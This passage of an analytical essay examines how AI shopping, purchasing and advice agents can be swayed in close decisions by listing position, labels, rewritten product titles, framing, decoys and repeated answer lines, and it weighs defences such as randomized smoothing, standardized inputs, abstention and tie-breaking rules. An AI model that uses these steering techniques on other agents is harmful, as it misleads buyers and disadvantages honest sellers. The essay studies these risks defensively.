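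If a point is worth $1,000 to the company, the steering costs it $250,000. If each contract brings a supplier $10,000 in profit, B gains $5 million and A loses the same amount. B therefore has a reason to spend up to $5 million on influencing the agent, but preventing this is worth at most $250,000 to the company. A made the better offer on 500 contracts and won none of them. If A goes out of business as a result, B will have no rival for the next 1,000 contracts, and the company could lose far more than half a point on each.

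Small changes to a product listing can move a lot of business between sellers. In an experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, AI agents repeatedly chose among eight products of the same kind. Another AI model then rewrote one product's title to appeal to the agent, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had a very large one. When a mouse pad's title was changed to add "Large" and move "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front, its share with GPT-4.1 rose by 21.8 points.

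The researchers measured sales, not the quality of the purchases, so the buyers may have lost little or nothing. Some rewritten titles may have helped them by making useful facts easier to find. But the other seven sellers together lost exactly the share that the eighth gained. The experiment let only one seller respond, and if all eight had rewritten their titles, much of the gain might have disappeared. Such gains may also be short-lived. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row.

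### When one value always loses

B's steering also changes what the company buys. It raises the suppliers' average mark for price from 61 to 70 and lowers their average mark for labour standards from 61 to 51.5, although the overall score drops only from 61 to 60.75. The company could defend each purchase, since few inspectors can measure labour standards to within half a point. Together, though, the purchases amount to a policy of favouring price. An agent that gave price 52% of the weight instead of 50% would also buy everything from B.

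This shouldn't worry the company if it always values a point for price as much as a point for labour standards, however many of each it already has, because the better prices make up for nearly all of the decline in labour standards. The objection works only if the individual scores leave out something that matters about the purchases as a whole. For instance, the company may have promised to place at least 40% of its orders with factories that score above 65 for labour standards. Steering reduces the share of orders that meet that standard from half to none, even though no single purchase breaks the promise. The money pump also turns a series of acceptable choices into a bad result.

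AI agents can consistently sacrifice one value to another even when nobody is manipulating them. In part of their shopping experiment, Cherep and colleagues told the agents something about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The agents then chose mainly by that preference and largely ignored other differences between the products. A user who cares somewhat about price may therefore get an agent that hardly ever pays more for quality.

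### When the scores are wrong

Bids with nearly equal scores may not be equally good for the company, because the weights or marks behind the scores may be wrong. If price deserves only 40% of the weight, the company loses 4.2 points on each contract that B flipped instead of half a point, and 2,100 points in total instead of 250. If price deserves 60%, the company gains 3.2 points on each. Such errors might balance out if they were unrelated to which contracts B flipped, but B may know more about its own factories than the company does. A factory that skimps on safety is cheaper to run, so B gains most from steering contracts where its labour mark is too high.

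AI shopping agents sometimes overlook real differences. In another test from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, agents saw eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one in 9.3% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 0.5%. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 points higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in 15.1% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%. The agents sometimes said that all the products were the same, or that the lower price was probably a display error. Missing a 1% discount costs a user very little, so these mistakes alone don't show that close calls are harmful.

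Agents can make more expensive mistakes by valuing things that are worth nothing to the user. In the study's main experiment, the researchers randomly varied the products' prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page, then estimated how much each one affected the agents' choices. This makes it possible to put a price on a nudge. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row raised its score by 1.224 in log-odds. Raising the price lowered the score by 1.623 for each unit of the price's natural logarithm. The price increase that exactly cancels the better position is therefore a factor of

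exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.13

A seller in the top row could charge 113% more than an otherwise identical seller below it and be just as likely to make the sale. The table gives the equivalent price difference for other changes. A negative number is the discount a seller would need to offset the change.

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
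| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Suppose a phone case costs $20 in the bottom row and an identical one costs $42.50 in the top row. The two options tie on Claude Sonnet 4's scale. The bounded-loss argument implies that tipping this choice does the user no harm, but the user pays $22.50 more if the agent takes the case in the top row.

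Sellers can buy a better position through advertising. The "Sponsored" label cancels only a small part of the benefit for Claude Sonnet 4, which would still accept a price about 96% higher for a sponsored product in the top row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label cancels most of the benefit, leaving only about 4%.

The largest of these figures are rough. About 95% of the prices in the experiment were within a factor of 1.8 of the original, so there is little direct evidence of what happens when a price doubles. The experiment assigned "Overall Pick" at random, but on a real site the label might be evidence of quality, so responding to it isn't always a mistake. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

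### Choosing the menu

Someone who controls which options appear together can create a near tie. Suppose supplier C scores 80, A scores 61 and B scores 60. C leads by 19 points, so a push of two points can't change the result. But if a broker leaves C off the shortlist, A leads B by only one point, and the same push wins the contract for B. The company then ends up with a supplier that scores one point below A and 20 below C. The bounded-loss argument doesn't cover the 19 points lost by omitting C, because it compares the chosen option only with the others on the list.

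A supplier can also create a near tie by worsening its own offer. Even without manipulation, C can beat A with an offer just above 61 instead of 80. If C can also push the agent by two points, an offer just above 59 is enough. C therefore designs its offer to leave the agent close to indifferent, much as the prosecutor designs an investigation that leaves the judge indifferent.

A supplier that chooses its own terms can make every contract close, so the company now loses nearly two points to the push on each contract of this kind, or almost 2,000 points over 1,000 contracts. With fixed offers and leads spread evenly between −10 and 10, the company lost only 100 points in total to the same push, because few contracts happened to be close enough to flip.

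In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, a sales line had a larger effect on models' choices when the two products were more closely matched. The average effect across all 17 models was about 15 percentage points for ordinary pairs, 20 for pairs with equal ratings and 32 when prices were equal too. The last two conditions used the same pairs of products, so different products can't explain the increase from 20 to 32. Equalizing the prices increased the effect in 16 of the 17 models. People who saw the ordinary pairs were 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product with the sales line, but the researchers didn't test people on the matched pairs.

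Some of these sales lines gave the agents a good reason to change their choice. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second-largest effect, and a good shopping agent should take a genuine offer of this kind into account. The slope of the logistic curve may also account for part of the increase, but the seller still benefits from the extra sales.

A manipulator can also add a decoy to the menu. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bösch (2025) in which decoys systematically influenced which products AI agents bought.

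### Nudging agents in a controlled game

In a shop, it is hard to tell whether an agent should respond to a label. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, used a game in which the value of each cue was known. Players chose among baskets that held different numbers of several kinds of prize. The numbers were hidden at first, and players spent points to reveal them one at a time. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the game, and the researchers compared them with people who had played it in an earlier study.

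In some rounds, the game offered players the basket with the most prizes as a default. People chose that basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% of the time without a default. Six AI models chose the default at least 99% of the time. In other rounds, the game suggested a random basket either before or after the player's first choice. The timing had no bearing on how good the suggestion was, but people took 35% of the early suggestions and 25% of the late ones. Eight models took the early suggestions significantly more often than people did. Many models took between 42% and 77% of the late suggestions, while OpenAI's o3 Mini took only 7%.

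The game also highlighted one kind of prize by letting players reveal its numbers for one point instead of three. Even when the highlighted prize wasn't the most valuable kind, people checked it first 57% of the time, and eight of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time. This was partly reasonable, since these checks used fewer points.

The most capable models were less suggestible. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people in their responses to any of the three cues. But GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at minimum reasoning effort. At medium effort, it accepted the default less often than people did, at more than 100 times the cost.

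Models that responded strongly to a nudge didn't always earn fewer points. The default was usually a good basket, and it raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175. Nearly all the models also earned between 175 and 179 points with it, including those that accepted it every time. Random suggestions were more harmful. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), GPT-4o earned about 171 points without suggestions and less than 159 with early ones. Random play earns 150 points, so the suggestions removed more than half of GPT-4o's advantage. They hardly changed people's earnings. The models also took some late suggestions that were worse than the basket they had already chosen.

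The main text of the 2026 paper doesn't report whether the cues had more effect when the baskets were close in value. The matched product pairs in the shopping experiment are therefore better evidence on that question.

Halimeh and colleagues had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated grocery store. Without a nudge, the models chose the target product about 50% of the time. When the store had already selected the target, they chose it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a lot of reasoning. When the store described the target as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with a lot of reasoning. More reasoning slightly reduced the effect of the default but slightly increased the effect of the satisfaction claim, which would be a good reason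 to choose the product if it were true.

Each product was the target for half of the agents, so the target's share would start at 50% even if every agent strongly preferred the same product in each pair. The 50% starting point is therefore not evidence that the choices were close. If the products were tied, raising the target's share from 50% to 96% took a push of about 3.2 in log-odds. If the agents had firm preferences, the push must have been strong enough to overcome most preferences for the other product.

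### Has anyone done this to real customers?

These experiments show that cues can change what AI agents choose, but the agents were shopping in simulated stores or playing a game, and the researchers decided which product or basket to promote. None of the experiments provides evidence of a seller systematically tipping the close choices of agents that buy for real customers. In an interview for *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep warned that third parties could exploit this sensitivity to influence other people's agents, but he didn't mention a known case.

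Such steering could also be hard to prove, because either option in a near tie is a defensible purchase. If two suppliers would normally split the close contracts evenly, one of them could easily win 55 out of 100 by chance. Winning 550 out of 1,000 would look suspicious, because it is more than three standard deviations above the expected 500, but few customers make 1,000 similar purchases. A platform or an AI company comparing purchases across many customers would have a better chance of noticing.

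## What makes close decisions harder to exploit?

A good remedy makes a decision harder to flip with list positions and sales lines, but no harder to flip with good evidence. An agent that always bought from supplier A would be impossible to manipulate, but it would also ignore an auditor who found A's fire exits locked. A remedy can widen the margin between the options, reduce the influence of irrelevant details, or change what the decider does near a tie.

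### Averaging over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* limits how hard a small change to an image can push a classifier. A program makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with two classes the winner stays the same for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

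R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of normally distributed values lie below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean.

| Winner's share of the copies | Guaranteed distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.025σ |
| 0.60 | 0.25σ |
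| 0.75 | 0.67σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ |

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the classifier answers "cat" for 99% of the copies and "dog" for 1%. When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of copies moves with it. The shift does the most harm if all the "dog" copies lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the cloud is 2.33σ from the cloud's centre, so the image has to move 2.33σ before half the copies are classified as "dog". With any other arrangement of the "dog" copies, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

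The proof holds for any classifier. On the scale Φ⁻¹(p), the slope of the smoothed classifier is at most 1/σ, so the formula is the bound m/L with L = 1/σ. This proves that a wide margin guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary, unlike margin consistency, which is a pattern researchers observed in some networks.

Smoothing helps when a classifier gives the same answer for nearly all noisy copies of an image but has a boundary very close in a few directions. It doesn't widen the margin, and an image whose top answer gets 51% of the noisy copies is still a near tie. It also doesn't help a linear decider such as the purchasing agent. Cohen and colleagues show that a smoothed linear classifier with two classes makes exactly the same decisions as the original.

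More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes images harder to recognize. It can hide a small detail that matters, such as a tumour on a scan, as well as an attacker's change. With σ at 0.25, the smoothed network classified 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a guarantee up to a distance of 0.5. With σ at 1, it classified 44% correctly, and only 12% correctly with a guarantee up to a distance of 3. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 photograph by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves it a distance of about 1.5.

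### Why wording is harder to smooth

Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) adds it to the network's internal layers. But a distance measured in those layers doesn't translate into the number of words someone would have to change. Other methods vary the words themselves. *SAFER* (2020) replaces each word at random with one from a prepared list and takes the most common answer. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and replaces them with similar ones.

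These methods suit attacks that swap a few words for near-synonyms, but they aren't designed for attacks that rewrite the whole request or add six copies of "The answer is B". The number of changed words also isn't a good measure of how much the meaning has changed. For example, replacing "locked" with "unlocked" in a report about fire exits changes only one word, but it should change the decision.

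A simpler kind of averaging offers no guarantee but can still cancel a known push. Suppose a shopping agent prefers A by 0.5 in log-odds, and being listed first adds 1 to a product's score relative to its rival. A then leads by 1.5 when it comes first and trails by 0.5 when it comes second. The average over both orders is 0.5, the agent's preference without the effect of position, because the push changes sign when the order is swapped. Averaging does not remove the effect of a sales line that appears under the same product in both orders.

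### Putting inputs into a standard form

A system can turn different descriptions of a decision into the same description before the decider sees them, instead of averaging over them. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, using requests for advice about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. Each request gave either the chance of a good outcome (for example, 60%) or the chance of not getting it (40%). The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

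The main experiment tested seven models on 240 scenarios. The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of comparisons, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios with more conversational requests.

| Version of the request | Answers that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| Conversational request | 34.2% |
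| The same, with an instruction to work out both probabilities and rely on them | 22.8% |
| The same, with both probabilities stated in a uniform way | 6.7% |

When the researchers repeated a conversational request unchanged, the answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons. The uniform statement left about the same amount of disagreement, because it made the two requests nearly identical and so almost eliminated the influence of their wording. The instruction was less effective, perhaps because it left the models to correct for the wording themselves.

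This remedy only works if someone knows which descriptions are equivalent and can convert one into the other. That is easy for a probability and its complement, but much harder for looser rewordings, such as "harmful ideology" and "a contested idea". A standard form can also favour one answer. If it always puts the chance of success first, users can no longer change the advice by choosing the wording, but all the advice might be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues measured consistency rather than correctness, and most of their scenarios have no agreed right answer.

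A form can also exclude evidence. If the purchasing agent reads only a price mark and a labour mark, suppliers can't sway it with "best seller", but an auditor has nowhere to report a locked fire exit. With a comments box, the auditor could report the exit, but suppliers could also enter sales lines.

### Giving the decider more evidence

More evidence can widen a margin and might also make the wording matter less. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. In some runs, a model could first read up to two, three or four cards with details such as costs, timing and side effects.

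Without cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the description emphasized losses. The gap was smaller with two cards in all six models. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 11 with two cards and 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, but rose to 66 with four.

Wording can influence a model just as strongly even when it changes the choice rates less. Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. With two cards, those rates were 99% and 55%. The gap fell from 79 points to 44, but the difference in log-odds was about 4.6 in both cases, though the second figure is rough because 99% means a single risky choice in 120 runs. The cards seem to have moved the model toward the safe option by about 3.1 in log-odds under either wording. This is a reasonable response to evidence, since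 most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. The shift made the safe choice firmer under gain wording, but under loss wording it turned a firm choice of the gamble into a near tie.

The prompt was also formatted differently when cards were available, which could account for some of the change. Whoever writes the cards can choose which option they favor.

### Allowing the answer "uncertain"

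A decider can also pass close cases to someone else. Suppose the purchasing agent refers a contract to a human buyer whenever neither supplier leads by more than one point. This replaces the agent's old boundary at zero with two new ones, at a one-point lead for A and a one-point lead for B.

Among the 1,000 contracts with leads spread evenly between −10 and 10 points, a one-point push won B 50 contracts on which A made the better offer. With referrals, the same push causes 50 contracts that A would have won to be referred, and 50 that would have been referred, on which B led by less than a point, to go to B. So 100 outcomes change instead of 50, but the agent no longer gives B any contract on which A made the better offer. A two-point push would again win B 50 such contracts automatically.

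The human buyer has to check 100 contracts, and the protection is only as good as the buyer's judgment. If B finds people easier to sway than software, it will want its cases referred to the buyer. A supplier can also gain from the delay if it keeps its current contract in the meantime.

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, answers crossed both new boundaries. Of 2,153 changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", and only 42 were between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 cases, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and advised against the action when it read the chance of failure. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Someone choosing the wording could therefore often decide whether the user got a warning or a noncommittal answer. A test that counted only reversals between "yes" and "no" would miss nearly all of these changes. We can't tell how many reversals the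 third answer prevented, because the researchers didn't test the models without it.

Smoothed classifiers have the same weakness. The program can classify only a limited number of noisy copies of each photograph, so it abstains when the vote among them is too close to call. With 100 copies per photograph, it abstained on 12% of images, and with 10,000, on 1%. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can bring the vote close to 50–50 with a change slightly smaller than the guaranteed distance. Such a change can often stop the program from answering, though it can't make the program give the wrong answer.

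### Where language models draw the line

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked language models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

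GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence in the first round had been about 77%. Confidence here means the model's probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose. The fitted curve implies that the model abstained about 73% of the time at 57% confidence and about 27% of the time at 97%.

Giving models an explicit confidence threshold for answering didn't produce a clean rule either. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and the threshold was about 46%, it should always have answered, but it abstained half the time. With the same instructions, Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Another model wrote 20 paraphrases of the instructions, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. The wording of a prompt can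 therefore change when a model abstains, even though abstaining is supposed to protect close decisions from changes in wording.

A strong push can also move a decision all the way across the abstention band. In Hu and Qu's experiment, when the repeated line flipped a correct answer, it raised the probability of the wrong answer to about 0.85 on average. A rule that referred answers with a probability below 0.77 would miss many of these flips. Abstention mainly helps against pushes that leave the decision close to a tie.

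A wide band also slows the agent's response to good evidence. When the auditor reported the locked fire exits, A went from leading B by one point to trailing by four. An agent that refers decisions to a human buyer when the lead is one point or less switches to B at once, but one that refers leads of up to five points has to wait for the buyer.

### Can a decider always tell that it is undecided?

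A decider with a third option still has to decide when to use it. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that this decision can take arbitrarily long. The principle is named after Buridan's ass, which starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

If the bales are at positions 0 and 1, a donkey that starts at either one stays there. If the donkey's position after t seconds depends continuously on where it starts, that position can't jump as the starting point changes, so some donkeys that start between the bales must still be between them after t seconds. This is true for every t, including one long enough for a donkey to starve. The same reasoning applies whenever a continuous input determines a choice between separate options. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017) gives the argument a general mathematical form.

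Lamport considers a driver at a railway crossing who plans to stop whenever he can't decide whether to cross. The driver must still decide whether he can decide, which can also be close. The purchasing agent has the same problem when the lead is exactly one point, because buying and referring are then tied.

Random noise makes it practically impossible to keep a donkey undecided on purpose, but it doesn't eliminate indecision, because it is as likely to push a donkey into indecision as out of it. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, no deadline guarantees a decision. But Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit the probability of being undecided falls exponentially with time, so engineers can make it negligible by waiting slightly longer.

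The argument about time matters more for a person with a few seconds to answer than for software that reads typed text, because the software's inputs aren't continuous and it can always compare two stored numbers quickly.

### Training a model to be decisive

If near-ties make a model easy to sway, training it to favor one option more strongly might help. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma and then judged them in pairs for quality. Training rewarded the arguments that won. The researchers hoped that training the model to argue better would also improve its judgments.

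They then tested the trained model on other material. For comparison, they showed the original model four carefully chosen examples instead of training it.

| Measure | Original model | After training | With four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that change with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Replies to advice posts that accept the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
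| Siding with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the effect of order, but afterward the model accepted the user's framing more often and did slightly worse at understanding fables. When a larger model scored the same replies, acceptance of the user's framing also rose after training, by 4.3 percentage points, although the two scorers often disagreed about individual replies.

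The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the most readily available premise, usually the one in the prompt. They didn't test this explanation or measure log-odds, so it isn't clear whether training widened the margins or reduced the effect of option order. Instruction tuning raises a similar question because it widened margins without clearly making models less sensitive.

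The improvement was specific to the task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. The study covers one small model, with a single training run for each setup, but it shows that the training would have looked successful if the only check had been whether verdicts stayed the same after reordering.

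### Breaking ties

A decider that can't refer close cases can settle them with a fixed rule, such as staying with the current supplier. The same bids then always get the same answer, so a supplier gains nothing by resubmitting its bid until the agent's randomness favours it. Other people can also check that the agent followed the rule. But suppliers can exploit a fixed rule if they can influence what it depends on. If the rule favours the first name in the alphabet, companies can rename themselves to win. If it always favours the lower price, a bid with better labour standards but a higher price loses every close case.

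With a coin toss, knowing the rule gives nobody an advantage, and neither value always loses. But the agent has to record the toss and refuse to repeat it, because a supplier that can submit the same bid three times has an 87.5% chance of winning at least once. A single result also doesn't show whether the toss was fair. The company can avoid both problems by tossing the coin once, in front of witnesses, and sticking to the result.

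Neither rule protects against someone who can change the scores themselves. The table compares ways of handling apparent leads of one point or less among the same 1,000 contracts with evenly spread leads.

| What the agent does with close contracts | Extra contracts B wins with a one-point push | Company's loss without the push, in points | Company's loss with the push, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
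| Takes the higher score | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Always chooses A | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Always chooses B | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Refers them to a buyer who always finds the better offer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B gains 50 contracts under each of the first four rules. A coin toss halves what B gains by crossing a boundary, but it creates a second one to cross. Always choosing A happens to cancel B's push, but it would make a push from A more harmful.

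Both kinds of rule also ignore real differences between close offers, so the company loses 25 points even when nobody manipulates anything. The band should therefore be no wider than the errors in the marks. A coin toss loses less when two options are on a par, because neither is worse.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used another way to detect ties during training. They had the model judge each pair of arguments in both orders and counted a tie if its preference changed. This stops position from deciding the winner, but the remaining verdicts can still be unreliable when the arguments are close. On human-written arguments that people rated almost equally, the verdicts that stayed the same in both orders matched the human preference only 55% of the time, or 57% for a model with 31 billion parameters. Where people strongly preferred one argument, both models agreed with them more than 93%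 of the time.

Lamport also mentions avoiding the choice by combining the options. Someone torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, and a company can split an order between suppliers. Suppose B's share of each order rises steadily from nothing when A leads by five points to everything when B leads by five. If all 1,000 contracts have leads of half a point, with each supplier ahead on half of them, a one-point push gains B the equivalent of 100 contracts instead of 500. But the company also gives part of every fairly close order to the worse supplier. With leads spread evenly between −10 and 10, it loses about 208 points this way even without manipulation, compared with the 25 points it would lose to a one-point push if it always chose the higher-scoring supplier. Many decisions, such as whether to have an operation, can't be split at all.
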